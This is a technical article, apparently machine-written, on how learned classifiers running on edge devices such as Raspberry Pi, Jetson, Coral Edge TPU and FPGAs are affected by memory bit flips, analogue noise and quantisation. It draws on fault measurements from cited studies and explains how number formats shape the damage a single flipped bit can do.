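# Robustness of learned classifiers to hardware noise and bit errors on edge devices

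## How hardware errors reach a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a second of sound, to one of a fixed set of classes. A learned classifier gets its rule from training, which adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the program labels most of the training examples correctly. After training, those numbers usually stay fixed. The classifier often runs on an edge device, a small computer or accelerator close to the sensor. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reasons for running it there: privacy, less network traffic, and response times that a distant server cannot guarantee.

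A classifier's arithmetic is only approximate on a real device, because memory bits flip, short number formats round values and analogue circuits add noise. Robustness to hardware errors is the degree to which a classifier still gives the answers it would have given on perfect hardware. Whether an error changes the answer depends on the error's size and location, and on how close the classifier already was to choosing another class.

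### What a classifier stores and computes

Most of the research concerns neural networks, which process an input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which are set during training and stored in the device's memory. It then adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results, called activations, are intermediate values that are computed anew for each input to the network and stay in memory only briefly. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Many networks also convert the scores into probabilities, which doesn't change their order or the class picked.

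The margin is the highest class score minus the second highest. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) uses this definition to study disturbed images, and it also applies to hardware errors. The class changes when another class's score reaches or passes that of the original choice. With scores of 4.0, 3.2 and 0.5, the margin is 0.8. If an error lowers the first score by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.4, the second class wins, 3.6 to 3.5. If an error raises all three scores by 5, the class stays the same. An error that moves every score by less than half the margin cannot change the class.

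Other classifiers store other things:

- A linear classifier is a single layer of weights with no hidden layers behind it.
- A decision tree stores thresholds, and compares one feature of the input with one threshold at each branch.
- A hyperdimensional classifier stores one very long vector per class, and picks the class whose vector most resembles the encoded input.

In a linear classifier, an error in a weight changes the score by the error times the matching input. For example, a classifier with weights (0.9, −0.4, 0.3) gives the input (1, 0.5, 1) a score of 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0. A positive score means class A and a negative one class B, so the answer is A. An error of −0.5 in the first weight lowers the score to 0.5, and the answer is still A. An error of −1.5 lowers it to −0.5, and the answer becomes B. The second input is only 0.5, so the second weight would need an error beyond −2.0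 to change the answer to B. When the first input is 0, no error in the first weight changes the score.

In a deep network, a wrong value must also have an effect that persists through the later layers to change the prediction. *MCEL* (2026) describes this for binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. A neuron's output in these networks changes only if bit flips push its sum across a threshold. Researchers had earlier tried to make such networks tolerate errors by optimising the margins of hidden neurons, but this failed. The proposed explanation was that a flip matters only if its effect reaches the output layer and changes the predicted class. Applying the margin to the output layer instead gave better results.

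### Where the device keeps the numbers

Edge devices commonly use three kinds of memory. SRAM is small, fast and on the same chip as the processor. DRAM is larger and slower, and is usually on separate chips. Flash keeps its contents without power, so it stores programs and files. A weight can have copies in all three at once, and an error in one copy lasts only as long as the device keeps using that copy.

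A single-board computer, such as the Raspberry Pi 5, is a general-purpose computer on one circuit board. The Pi 5 has 1 to 16 GB of DRAM, depending on the version, and a slot for a microSD card, which is flash memory. The program typically copies the model's weights from a file on the card into DRAM. During inference, when the trained model runs on an input, weights and activations pass through the processor's SRAM caches, which include 512 KB per core and 2 MB shared by all cores.

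A GPU module adds a graphics processor that does many multiplications in parallel. On the Jetson Orin Nano, the main processor and the GPU share 4 or 8 GB of DRAM (NVIDIA data sheet, 2026). Some memories carry an error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let the memory correct or detect a small number of flipped bits per word. Among the Orin modules, NVIDIA lists ECC memory only for the AGX Orin Industrial. The Nano's processor cores have their own ECC hardware, but it can't be switched on, according to a reply in the developer-forum thread *ECC on Jetson Orin Nano*.

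Google's Coral USB accelerator is a co-processor that receives data from a host computer. It contains an Edge TPU, a chip that computes in 8-bit integers. According to *Edge TPU Compiler*, Coral's guide to the software that prepares models for the chip, the Edge TPU has roughly 8 MB of SRAM. The program takes up part of this memory, and the rest holds weights, allocated one whole layer at a time. Layers that do not fit are loaded from external memory at run time. The weights in SRAM stay there between inferences until another model displaces them, so a wrong bit in them can meanwhile affect every input. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* that the buffers feeding the chip's multipliers have no error protection.

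Microcontrollers have far less memory. In *DeepEdgeBench*, Baller, Jindal and colleagues (2021) compared a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Jetson Nano, each with 4 GB of DRAM, with an Arduino board that has 256 KB of SRAM and 1 MB of flash. On such a chip, the weights stay in flash beside the program, and SRAM holds the activations. For example, the speech model measured by Zhang and colleagues occupies 18.7 KB but used only 11.8 KB of SRAM when running. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) warns that a model that exceeds the available SRAM can fail silently, which someone looking for hardware faults could easily mistake for one.

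A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit a designer defines by loading a configuration. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions* (Antunes and Podobas, 2025) describes two common layouts. In one, all layers run in turn on the same multipliers, and a shared on-chip buffer holds weights and activations. In the other, every layer has its own multipliers and memory blocks. In both layouts, the chip also stores the configuration, which makes up the vast majority of the stored bits on the common SRAM-based FPGAs. A bit flip in the configuration can alter the circuit even when every weight stays correct.

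An analogue array does its arithmetic inside the memory. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) describes a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device's electrical conductance encodes one weight. The circuit applies the inputs as voltages on the rows. Each device passes a current equal to conductance times voltage, and the currents add up along the columns, so each column produces a sum of products in one step. An analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) then turns each column's current into a number. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) considers designs in which the weights stay in the arrays throughout inference, while digital logic combines the converted results and handles operations that have no fixed weights.

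Every device above except the analogue array computes digitally, including the Raspberry Pi and Jetson boards. They represent numbers as bits, so a voltage fluctuation doesn't change a number unless it is large enough to flip a bit. Analogue noise reaches these boards mainly through sensors and the converters that digitise their signals. A camera image is already noisy when it arrives as digital pixels, and the Jetson Orin Nano has a dedicated circuit that reduces the noise and corrects bad pixels. Adding random noise to the weights of a model that will run on a Jetson therefore tests for an error that the board's arithmetic does not make.

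### Noise, flipped bits and rounding

Analogue noise typically shifts many values slightly. In the worked example, it might turn the weights into (0.93, −0.46, 0.26), for a score of 0.96, and into something slightly different on the next run. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) separates read noise, which gives a conductance a new value at each evaluation, from programming error, which is the imprecision with which the circuit first wrote the weight, and from drift, the slow change in conductance afterwards. Read noise varies between runs, but a physical chip keeps its programming errors from one inference to the next, so the simulations in *RACE-AIMC* give each simulated chip a lasting error pattern instead of drawing a new one on every call. Averaging repeated runs on one chip therefore reduces read noise but not programming error.

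A flipped bit changes a single stored value, by a tiny or enormous amount depending on the bit's position. Flipping the sign bit of the first weight changes 0.9 to −0.9, an error of −1.8, which is enough to reverse the answer. The bit error rate, p, is the probability that the device reads any one stored bit wrongly. The person detector that Zhang and colleagues ran takes up about 300 KB, or 2.4 million bits, so at p = 10⁻⁶ it would contain between two and three wrong bits on average.

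Rounding comes from quantisation, which represents numbers with few bits and so moves each value to the nearest allowed step. With steps of 0.5, the example weights become (1.0, −0.5, 0.5) and the score becomes 1.25. On a digital device, rounding is fixed once the model is deployed, so the same input always gives the same score. A developer can therefore measure the whole effect of rounding in advance by running the quantised model once over a test set, whereas measuring the effect of noise or bit flips takes many runs. Analogue arrays also round values, in the ADC. Karfakis and Gupta describe a trade-off in choosing the ADC's input range, since a wide range makes the steps coarse and a narrow one cuts off large values.

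### How long a fault lasts

A one-off fault corrupts a single computation. It is typically a wrong activation, which the next input overwrites. A persistent fault, such as a flipped bit in the working copy of a weight or in an FPGA's configuration, lasts until something rewrites the affected memory. A permanent fault is physical damage, such as a memory cell stuck at 0, and remains after the model is reloaded or the power is switched off and on. A soft error is any wrong bit or signal caused by a passing disturbance that doesn't damage the hardware, so it can be one-off or persistent.

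*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) shows how severe a persistent fault can be. The team fired single electromagnetic pulses from a small coil at a USB accelerator running three image classifiers. At the most sensitive spots, accuracy fell below 5% in 18 to 31% of trials and stayed there until the team reloaded the model. Pulses had the same effect when the accelerator was idle with the model already loaded, so checking the model only at loading time would miss the fault. These percentages are not failure rates in the field, because the team had searched for the spots and pulse settings that caused faults.

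### What happens to the answer

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) classifies the consequences of a fault using a scheme that Coelho and colleagues also use for the Edge TPU. The table applies this scheme to the worked example.

| Outcome | What happens | In the example | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
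| No effect | The output is identical | The wrong weight meets an input of 0 | Masked |
| Tolerable corruption | Scores change, the class does not | Error of −0.5 on the first weight | Tolerable silent data corruption |
| Critical corruption | The class changes | Error of −1.5 on the first weight | Critical silent data corruption |
| Crash or hang | The program or device stops | No score appears | Detected unrecoverable error |

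Silent data corruption is a wrong output that comes with no warning. A crash is easier to notice. Kučerák and colleagues, for example, had a program switch the accelerator's power off and on whenever it failed to respond within five seconds. Whether a fault causes a crash or silent corruption depends partly on where it occurs. Antunes and Podobas cite radiation tests of an FPGA accelerator in which faults that crashed the system mostly hit the parts that move data and schedule instructions, while faults that lowered accuracy mostly hit the part that does the arithmetic.

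Here, a fault is "critical" if it changes the classifier's output class, even though the change may occasionally correct a wrong answer. Test-set accuracy is a coarser measure because changes in opposite directions can cancel. *Silent Blindness* (2026), a simulation study of malware detectors, found that on average 72.3% of faults in decision trees moved both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, but some of those faults may still have changed the verdict on individual programs. In that study, "critical" faults are those that lower the detection rate by at least five percentage points, so its counts are not comparable with counts of changed classes.

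## Finding out which errors the device produces

The damage from a hardware error depends on how long the error lasts and whether other errors occur close to it. For example, a failing column of memory cells can corrupt thousands of weights at once. The physical cause determines both properties.

Manufacturers set supply voltages and clock speeds with a safety margin, so a board at its rated settings makes few errors. Most of the measurements below come from hardware that researchers ran outside those settings, usually to save energy. These measurements show how circuits fail, but their error rates, often near 1%, do not apply to a Raspberry Pi or Jetson running at its rated settings.

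### SRAM below its minimum voltage

An SRAM cell holds a bit in two inverters, circuits that output the opposite of their input. Each inverter feeds the other, so the pair stays in one of two states while it has power. Small manufacturing differences give every cell a preferred state. *MATIC* (Kim, Howe and colleagues, 2017) explains that at low voltage, reading a cell can flip it into that state. The cell then stays there, and later reads return the same wrong value. If the cell was already in its preferred state, no error occurs.

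Cells can also fail to change when the circuit writes to them, or deliver their value too late when read. In the simulations of *A Timing Yield Model for SRAM Cells in Sub/Near-threshold Voltages* (2022), one low-voltage condition produced write failures in 72% of cases, late reads in 15% and flips during reading in less than 0.001%. Allowing more time fixes late reads but not flipped cells. At still lower voltages, around 0.2 V, the transistors' own electrical noise can flip a bit, according to *Variability-Aware Noise-Induced Dynamic Instability of Ultra-Low-Voltage SRAM Bitcells* (2024). This noise is random, so the next flip may occur in a different cell.

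The minimum voltage, V_min, is the lowest voltage at which a test finds no errors. Below it, the bit error rate grows roughly exponentially, so each equal step down in voltage multiplies the rate by about the same factor. For example, if the rate doubled every 10 mV, a drop of 100 mV would multiply it by about 1,000.

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, report this exponential rise in 32 SRAM arrays of 512 × 64 bits each, on a chip made in a 14 nm process. The test consisted of writing a value to each cell, reading it back and counting the mismatches. Together the arrays hold about a million bits, so a single failing cell corresponds to p ≈ 10⁻⁶, the lowest nonzero rate the test can measure. Accepting p = 1% would save roughly 30% of the energy per memory access compared with running at V_min.

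V_min differs widely between devices. The SRAM on the 65 nm chip that Kim and colleagues built has a rated voltage of 0.9 V. At room temperature, its first errors appeared at 0.53 V, and all reads failed near 0.4 V. By contrast, the cell simulated in *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026) still had an error rate of about 0.25% at 1.0 V. A voltage-error curve from one design therefore can't predict the error rate of another at the same voltage. V_min also depends on memory size, because a larger memory is more likely to contain an unusually weak cell.

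A cell that fails at one voltage usually fails at lower voltages as well, so lowering the voltage adds new errors to the existing ones. The pattern of errors differs between arrays and chips because it comes from chance differences in manufacturing. A map of the weak cells in one device therefore does not show where they are in another of the same model.

The error patterns can also differ in kind. Stutz and colleagues report measurements for three chips at several voltages, and some are shown below as percentages of all bits. "Persistent" errors recur at every access at the given voltage.

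| Chip | All errors (p) | 0 read as 1 | 1 read as 0 | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.866 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 2.744 | 1.27 | 1.47 | 1.223 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.115 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.597 | 0.496 | 0.0995 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 2.297 | 1.81 | 0.48 | 0.204 |

On chip 1, errors are scattered roughly at random, and flips from 0 to 1 are about as common as flips from 1 to 0. On chip 2, errors line up along columns, and about four in five turn a 0 into a 1. The map of chip 2 is 128 bits wide, so each row holds sixteen 8-bit weights if the device stores them one after another. Each column then holds the same bit position of every sixteenth weight. If that position is the most significant bit, a faulty column causes large errors in many weights.

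Stutz and colleagues write that most errors persist across accesses, but in their figures the persistent share is about 45% on chip 1 and 10% on chip 2 at p ≈ 1%. On chip 3, the total error rate nearly quadrupled while the persistent rate stayed the same. Anyone who profiles a memory should therefore read it several times before treating its errors as fixed.

### Late signals in logic

A processor's logic has one clock cycle to finish each step. Lower voltage slows the transistors, and a faster clock shortens the cycle. If a signal arrives too late, the circuit stores the wrong value. The error affects one computation unless the program keeps the result, and it can recur under the same conditions.

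The supply voltage also drops briefly when many circuits become active together. These drops, called droops, make errors cluster in time. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (Papadimitriou, Chatzidimitriou and colleagues, 2020) surveys measurements of how much voltage margin chips have against droops. Three samples of an ARM server processor rated at 980 mV ran single-core programs safely at voltages as low as 860 to 900 mV, depending on the chip and the program. On a later model, droops reached 55 to 65 mV when all the core pairs were busy at full speed. With every core busy, the choice of program hardly changed the lowest safe voltage, but a slower clock lowered it by up to 12%.

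Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute about 0.1 V of the voltage margin on older NVIDIA graphics cards to voltage noise, 0.07 V to manufacturing differences and 0.02 V to temperature. Some voltage droops affected a small group of neighbouring cores, and others affected the whole chip. A board that passes a test while nearly idle may therefore fail under the load of a real classifier.

### DRAM with too little voltage, time or refresh

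A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every cell, typically every 64 ms. If refreshes are too far apart, the leakiest cells lose their values first. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back, and it stays until the program writes to the cell again.

Low voltage causes errors mainly by slowing the memory down. In *Voltron*, Chang, Yağlıkçı and colleagues (2018) tested 124 DDR3L chips from three manufacturers, all rated at 1.35 V. Most worked without errors at voltages considerably below that. When errors did appear at lower voltages, they disappeared once the memory controller allowed more time for opening a row, restoring its charge and preparing for the next row. Even at 1.15 V, the chips lost no data to leakage within the normal refresh interval at either 20 °C or 70 °C.

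When there were few errors, they clustered in certain regions of a chip. *Understanding Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern DRAM Chips* (2017), the full account of the same experiment, could not confirm why, because manufacturers keep their circuit designs secret. The error rates and the effect of heat also differed greatly between manufacturers.

Koppula, Orosa and colleagues (2019), in *EDEN*, turned such observations into four error models for neural networks. All of them start from a share of weak cells and the probability that a weak cell gives a wrong value:

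- The uniform model scatters the errors at random.
- The bitline model gives each column its own share of weak cells and its own failure probability.
- The wordline model does the same for each row.
- The data-dependent model gives stored 0s and 1s different failure probabilities.

The fourth model reflects the finding that opening rows too quickly mostly turned 0s into 1s, while low voltage mostly turned 1s into 0s. Koppula and colleagues fitted all four models to the errors of a real memory and chose the one most likely to have produced them. If two models fitted about equally well, they preferred the uniform model, which ran 1.3 times faster. The errors stayed stable for days while the temperature remained within 5 °C of the profiling temperature.

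### Flash, particle strikes, heat and ageing

Flash also stores bits as charge, but it has to hold that charge for years. Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017), in *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, note that errors can arise when such memory is written, when it is read, or while it holds data. Storage systems normally correct these errors by storing 10 to 20% more bits. An error that escapes correction persists through restarts, because the device copies it into working memory each time it loads the model. Only a fresh copy of the file removes it. The study assumed that bit flips were independent, so it doesn't show whether flash errors cluster.

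Particle strikes cause soft errors. A neutron, for example, can release enough charge in a chip to flip a stored bit or disturb a passing signal. The flipped bit stays wrong until something overwrites it, but the cell is no more likely to fail again. One strike can upset several neighbouring cells, but separate strikes occur at unrelated places and times.

Heat and ageing mostly change how often the other errors occur. Koppula and colleagues report more DRAM errors at higher temperatures and recommend a separate error model for each operating temperature. In SRAM simulations, write failures and late reads were also very sensitive to temperature. Ageing permanently slows transistors and uses up part of the safety margin, so test results from a new board may not hold for an old one. Koppula and colleagues suggest repeating the profiling periodically.

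### The independent-flip model

Most simulations replace all this with the independent-flip model, in which every stored bit has the same probability p of being wrong. Stutz and colleagues draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each bit and flip the bit if the number is at most p. Raising p while keeping the same random numbers preserves the old errors and adds new ones, as lowering the voltage does in a real memory. A new set of random numbers represents another chip.

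The model makes four assumptions that a real memory may violate:

- All bits are equally likely to fail, wherever they are.
- An error in one bit makes an error in its neighbour no more likely.
- Flips from 0 to 1 are as likely as flips from 1 to 0.
- A faulty cell gives a wrong value at every access.

Without the fourth assumption, p is the share of faulty cells multiplied by the probability that a faulty cell errs when the device uses it. p is 1% if 1% of cells always fail or if 2% of cells fail half the time, but in the second case the errors change from run to run. Repeating an inference and comparing the answers could therefore expose the intermittent faults but not the constant ones.

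The expected number of flipped bits is p × m × W, where m is the number of bits per weight and W is the number of weights. The image classifier that Stutz and colleagues used has about 5.5 million weights, or about 44 million bits at 8 bits per weight. The chance of at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)^(mW), or about 1 − e^(−pmW) when p is small.

| Bit error rate p | Expected flipped bits | Chance of at least one |
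|---|---|---|
| 1% | 440,000 | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 44,000 | practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 44 | practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.44 | 36% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0044 | 0.4% |

At p = 1%, about 7.7% of the weights contain at least one wrong bit. The number of flips hardly varies between simulated chips, with a standard deviation of about 660, so differences in accuracy come almost entirely from where the flips land. At p = 10⁻¹⁰, more than 99% of simulated chips have no flipped bits. Average accuracy is then almost uninformative, and it is more useful to measure the effect of a single flip.

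The calculation covers only the weights. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues also inject errors into inputs and activations in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), because a chip's SRAM holds those too.

### How a wrong model misleads

Stutz and colleagues trained a classifier to tolerate random bit flips, then tested it with the measured errors of two chips. On chip 1, where errors are scattered, it misclassified 9.37% of test images at a bit error rate of about 2.75%. On chip 2, where errors align along columns, it misclassified 9.00% at a bit error rate of about 1.08%. Someone who knew only the bit error rates would have expected far fewer misclassifications on chip 2.

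*MoRS* (Yüksel, Salami and colleagues, 2021) offers a more direct test of the uniform model, using fault maps from FPGA boards whose SRAM blocks ran at reduced voltage. On the board with the most faults, 23,706 of about 34 million bits failed at the lowest working voltage, which is 0.07% overall, or an average of 11.5 per block. About 90% of the 2,060 blocks contained no faults, whereas independent faults would have appeared in practically every block. The error rate inside the faulty blocks was about 0.7%, ten times the overall rate. A layer of the network could therefore have no faults at all or far more than its share.

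Faults also formed patterns inside the blocks. Each row holds 16 bits, and two faults in the same row were most often eight bits apart. Each row stores two 8-bit weights, so such a pair affects the same bit position in both weights. Faults were also more common in the first cells of a row, so the networks lost more accuracy when those cells held the most significant bits.

Yüksel and colleagues then injected three sets of faults into small image classifiers: the measured faults, random faults, and faults generated by a model fitted to the row and column patterns. The random faults matched the measured number of faulty bits and faulty blocks, but they gave accuracies up to 23 percentage points away from those under the measured faults. With the fitted model, the difference never exceeded about 6 points. The largest gap occurred in an 8-bit network for handwritten digits that reached only 83%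 accuracy without faults, so a more accurate network might show a smaller gap. With 1-bit weights, the choice of fault model made almost no difference.

The uniform model is still a reasonable start when nothing is known about the memory, and it fits chip 1 well. Using it to certify a particular device is risky. An easy precaution is to repeat the simulation with the same number of flips concentrated in a few columns, rows or blocks. If accuracy changes little, the exact pattern of errors matters less.

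### Checking a real board

The first step is to identify the hardware, including its memory chips. Raspberry Pi (2026) lists the Compute Module 5, an embedded relative of the Raspberry Pi 5, with LPDDR4x memory "with ECC support". But modules with the same name can contain different memory. Raspberry Pi's *PCN 47* (2026), a product change notice, lists 13 additional memory parts from six manufacturers. The DRAM tests found large differences between manufacturers, so a test report should record the part number printed on the memory chip. It should also record the firmware version, which `vcgencmd version` displays. The exact module matters for Jetson boards too, since NVIDIA lists ECC memory for only one of the Orin modules.

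A data sheet gives the permitted voltages and temperatures, but usually no bit error rate. Any ECC it lists may not protect stored data. An LPDDR5X data sheet from the distributor Farnell, for example, lists a main supply of 1.01 to 1.12 V and optional "link ECC", which protects data only while it moves between the processor and the memory.

The next step is to check the system logs. On Linux, the EDAC drivers count corrected and uncorrected memory errors if the memory controller reports them. Some memory chips correct errors internally without reporting them, and memory without ECC cannot detect them, so an empty log does not prove that there were no errors. On a Raspberry Pi, `vcgencmd get_throttled` shows whether the supply voltage has dropped too low or the processor has overheated since the last boot.

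The error rate has to be measured. A basic memory test writes a known pattern, reads it twice, and records the address, bit position and direction of every error. Kim and colleagues profiled their SRAM in much the same way. The test should be repeated with the inverted pattern, because a cell biased toward 1 shows no error while it stores a 1. It should cover far more memory than the processor's caches, or it will mostly test the caches. It should also run at the temperature and load expected in use.

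| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The second read is correct | A late signal or a disturbed transfer |
| Both reads are wrong, but the error doesn't return after rewriting | A particle strike or another passing disturbance |
| The same bit fails again after rewriting | A weak or damaged cell |
| Errors appear only after the data has sat for a while | Leaking charge |
| Errors disappear at a lower clock speed | Too little time for signals to arrive |
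| The model file no longer matches its checksum | An error in flash or a failed write |

If a test of n independent bits finds no errors, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. One error-free pass over 1 GB, or 8 billion bits, puts this upper limit near 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which means fewer than 0.02 expected flips in the 44-million-bit classifier. Clustered errors weaken the limit, because a test can miss a bad region. Rereading the same cells doesn't increase coverage. The chance of detecting a particle strike depends on the length of the test as well as the number of bits, and a short test will probably detect none.

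Programs can't write test patterns to some memories, such as the buffers inside an Edge TPU. The practical test for these is to run the same inputs many times and compare the raw scores with those from a known good device. On hardware that computes in integers, any difference points to a fault. On a GPU, tiny differences can be harmless, because some routines add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which changes the rounding.

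## Choosing a number format

The number format determines how a device turns each weight into bits, which affects both the size of the rounding errors and the damage a flipped bit can do. A format that rounds accurately can still be vulnerable to bit flips. In 32-bit floating point, for example, rounding errors are tiny, but a single flip can ruin a whole network.

The hardware may leave little choice of number format. The Edge TPU computes only in 8-bit integers, while the processors on a Raspberry Pi or Jetson board also handle floating-point numbers.

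### How the bits encode a weight

Each bit of an integer has a place value. In two's complement, the usual form for signed integers, the place values of an 8-bit integer are −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer is the sum of the place values of the bits that are 1, so it lies between −128 and 127. A 4-bit signed integer has the place values −8, 4, 2 and 1, so it lies between −8 and 7. In an unsigned 8-bit integer, the top bit has a place value of +128, so the range is 0 to 255.

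Most weights are fractions, so the software also stores a step size, or scale, and computes each weight as the step times the integer. With a step of 1/127, the integers from −127 to 127 cover the weights from −1 to 1. Many programs also store a zero-point, the integer that stands for a weight of 0. They compute the weight as step × (integer − zero-point), which allows a lopsided range such as −0.2 to 1.

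A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits and fraction bits. For ordinary values, the number is ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − bias), where the bias is a constant that allows negative powers of two.

- FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, with a bias of 127.
- FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, with a bias of 15. Its largest value is 65,504.
- BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. It is the top half of an FP32 number, so it has nearly the same range but far less precision.

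The table shows how each format stores 0.9. Spaces separate the sign, exponent and fraction.

| Format | Stored bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 01111110 11001100110011001100110 | 0.89999998 |
| FP16 | 0 01110 1100110011 | 0.8999 |
| BF16 | 0 01111110 1100110 | 0.8984 |
| 8-bit integer, step 1/127 | 01110010 (114) | 0.8976 |
| 4-bit integer, step 1/7 | 0110 (6) | 0.857 |

### Rounding error

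If B-bit integers cover the weights from −q to q, the step is Δ = q / (2^(B−1) − 1). For q = 1, that is 0.0079 at 8 bits and 0.143 at 4 bits. Rounding to the nearest step leaves an error between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If all errors in that interval are equally likely, the mean squared error is Δ²/12. The typical error is the square root of this, about 0.29Δ, which is 0.0023 at 8 bits and 0.041 at 4 bits.

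When a layer sums its products, each weight's rounding error is multiplied by its input. The mean squared error of the sum is Δ²/12 × |x|², where Δ is the rounding step and |x|² is the sum of the squared inputs. For the linear classifier with weights (0.9, −0.4, 0.3) and input (1, 0.5, 1), |x|² is 2.25, so the formula predicts a typical error of 0.003 at 8 bits and 0.06 at 4 bits. The rounded weights give scores of 0.996 at 8 bits and 0.929 at 4 bits, compared with 1.0 for the unrounded weights.

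Some programs convert a number to an integer by dropping everything after the decimal point. This truncation causes an error of up to one step, Δ, and its mean squared error is Δ²/3, four times that of rounding to the nearest integer. It also moves every weight toward zero, so the errors are less likely to cancel.

Floating-point rounding error is proportional to the size of the number. It is at most about 0.00001% in FP32, 0.05% in FP16 and 0.4% in BF16, or twice that if the program truncates. Small weights therefore keep their precision, while an integer format rounds any weight smaller than half a step to zero.

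**Clipping** replaces each value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Suppose one weight in a layer is 1.0 and all the others lie within ±0.25. A range of ±1 represents every weight but leaves most of the steps unused. A range of ±0.25 makes the step four times smaller and the mean squared rounding error sixteen times smaller, but it clips the large weight to 0.25, an error of 0.75. Activations pose the same problem, and their range also depends on the input. The software usually estimates this range by running the classifier on a sample of typical inputs, so an unusual input can later produce activations outside it.

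**Accumulator width.** The accumulator is the register that holds the running sum of products, and it needs many more bits than the weights. The product of two signed 8-bit integers can reach 16,384. Adding two such products can overflow a signed 16-bit accumulator, while a 32-bit one can hold the sum of 131,071. Overflow typically wraps a large positive sum around to a negative one. This looks like a hardware fault, but it happens every time the same input is used. Short floating-point accumulators lose small terms instead. For example, adding 1 to 2,048 in FP16 gives 2,048.

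Gracia-Morán, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino*, encountered the accumulator problem on an Arduino Uno with 2 KB of SRAM. Their 8-bit network multiplied 32-bit integers when it rescaled its sums, and the board's software could not hold the 64-bit products. They solved this by alternating partial sums with one-bit shifts. The network was so small that using 8-bit integers did not save time or working memory. A run took 2.9 ms, against 2.6 ms in FP32, and the program's variables took up 658 bytes instead of 265, probably because lookup tables replaced a slow function.

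### Quantising after or during training

Post-training quantisation converts a trained model. Quantisation-aware training rounds the numbers when calculating the output during training, but applies the updates to full-precision copies of the weights. The model can then learn weights that still work after rounding.

Vergani, Utaegbulam and colleagues (2026), in *Physics at the Edge*, compared the two methods on a Coral Edge TPU. They trained four image networks to sort simulated neutrino interactions in a liquid-argon detector into three classes, using 17,338 images for training and 5,000 for testing. For quantisation-aware training, they fine-tuned the trained networks with simulated rounding. The Edge TPU's compiler takes model files from TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running compact models. The table gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the three classes.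 Guessing scores 33.3%.

| Network | Before quantisation | Quantised after training: TensorFlow Lite | Same model on Edge TPU | Quantised during training: TensorFlow Lite | Same model on Edge TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 87.5% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| DenseNet-169 | 83.6% | 70.1% | 80.1% | 81.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50V2 | 79.3% | 66.9% | 61.5% | 67.5% | 46.2% |
| EfficientNetV2B0 | 80.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 53.9% | 33.4% |

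Inception V3 lost no measurable accuracy after quantisation, given the test set's uncertainty of about 0.5 points, but EfficientNetV2B0 assigned every image to one class. Vergani and colleagues point to three components of EfficientNetV2B0 that are known to quantise poorly: depthwise convolutions, the Swish activation function, and squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale whole channels. A depthwise convolution gives each channel its own small filter. The filters can differ widely in range, so a quantisation step that suits one is too coarse for another. EfficientNet-Lite, a version for integer hardware, omits Swish and the squeeze-and-excitation blocks.

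Fine-tuning helped DenseNet-169 and EfficientNetV2B0 in TensorFlow Lite. After fine-tuning, EfficientNetV2B0 scored 83.5% with simulated rounding but 53.9% once converted to integers. The fine-tuning simulated rounding only in the convolutional and dense layers, so the conversion may have added rounding that was absent from training.

The differences between TensorFlow Lite and the Edge TPU are harder to explain, because both should perform essentially the same integer operations on the same model. DenseNet-169 lost 25 points on the Edge TPU in one case and gained 10 in the other. Vergani and colleagues could not trace the cause because the Edge TPU's compiler is proprietary. They trained each network only once, so the ranking of the four is limited evidence about other tasks, but this does not affect the comparison of one trained model on two platforms.

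A test for hardware faults therefore needs a fault-free baseline from the same compiled model on the same kind of device. Someone who compared a faulty Edge TPU with the TensorFlow Lite result for DenseNet-169 could blame the hardware for a 25-point drop caused by the compiler or its settings.

### What a single flip does

FP32 stores 0.5 with an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The other 31 bits are far less dangerous:

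| Flipped bit in FP32 | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| One of the next six exponent bits | between 0 and 0.125 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

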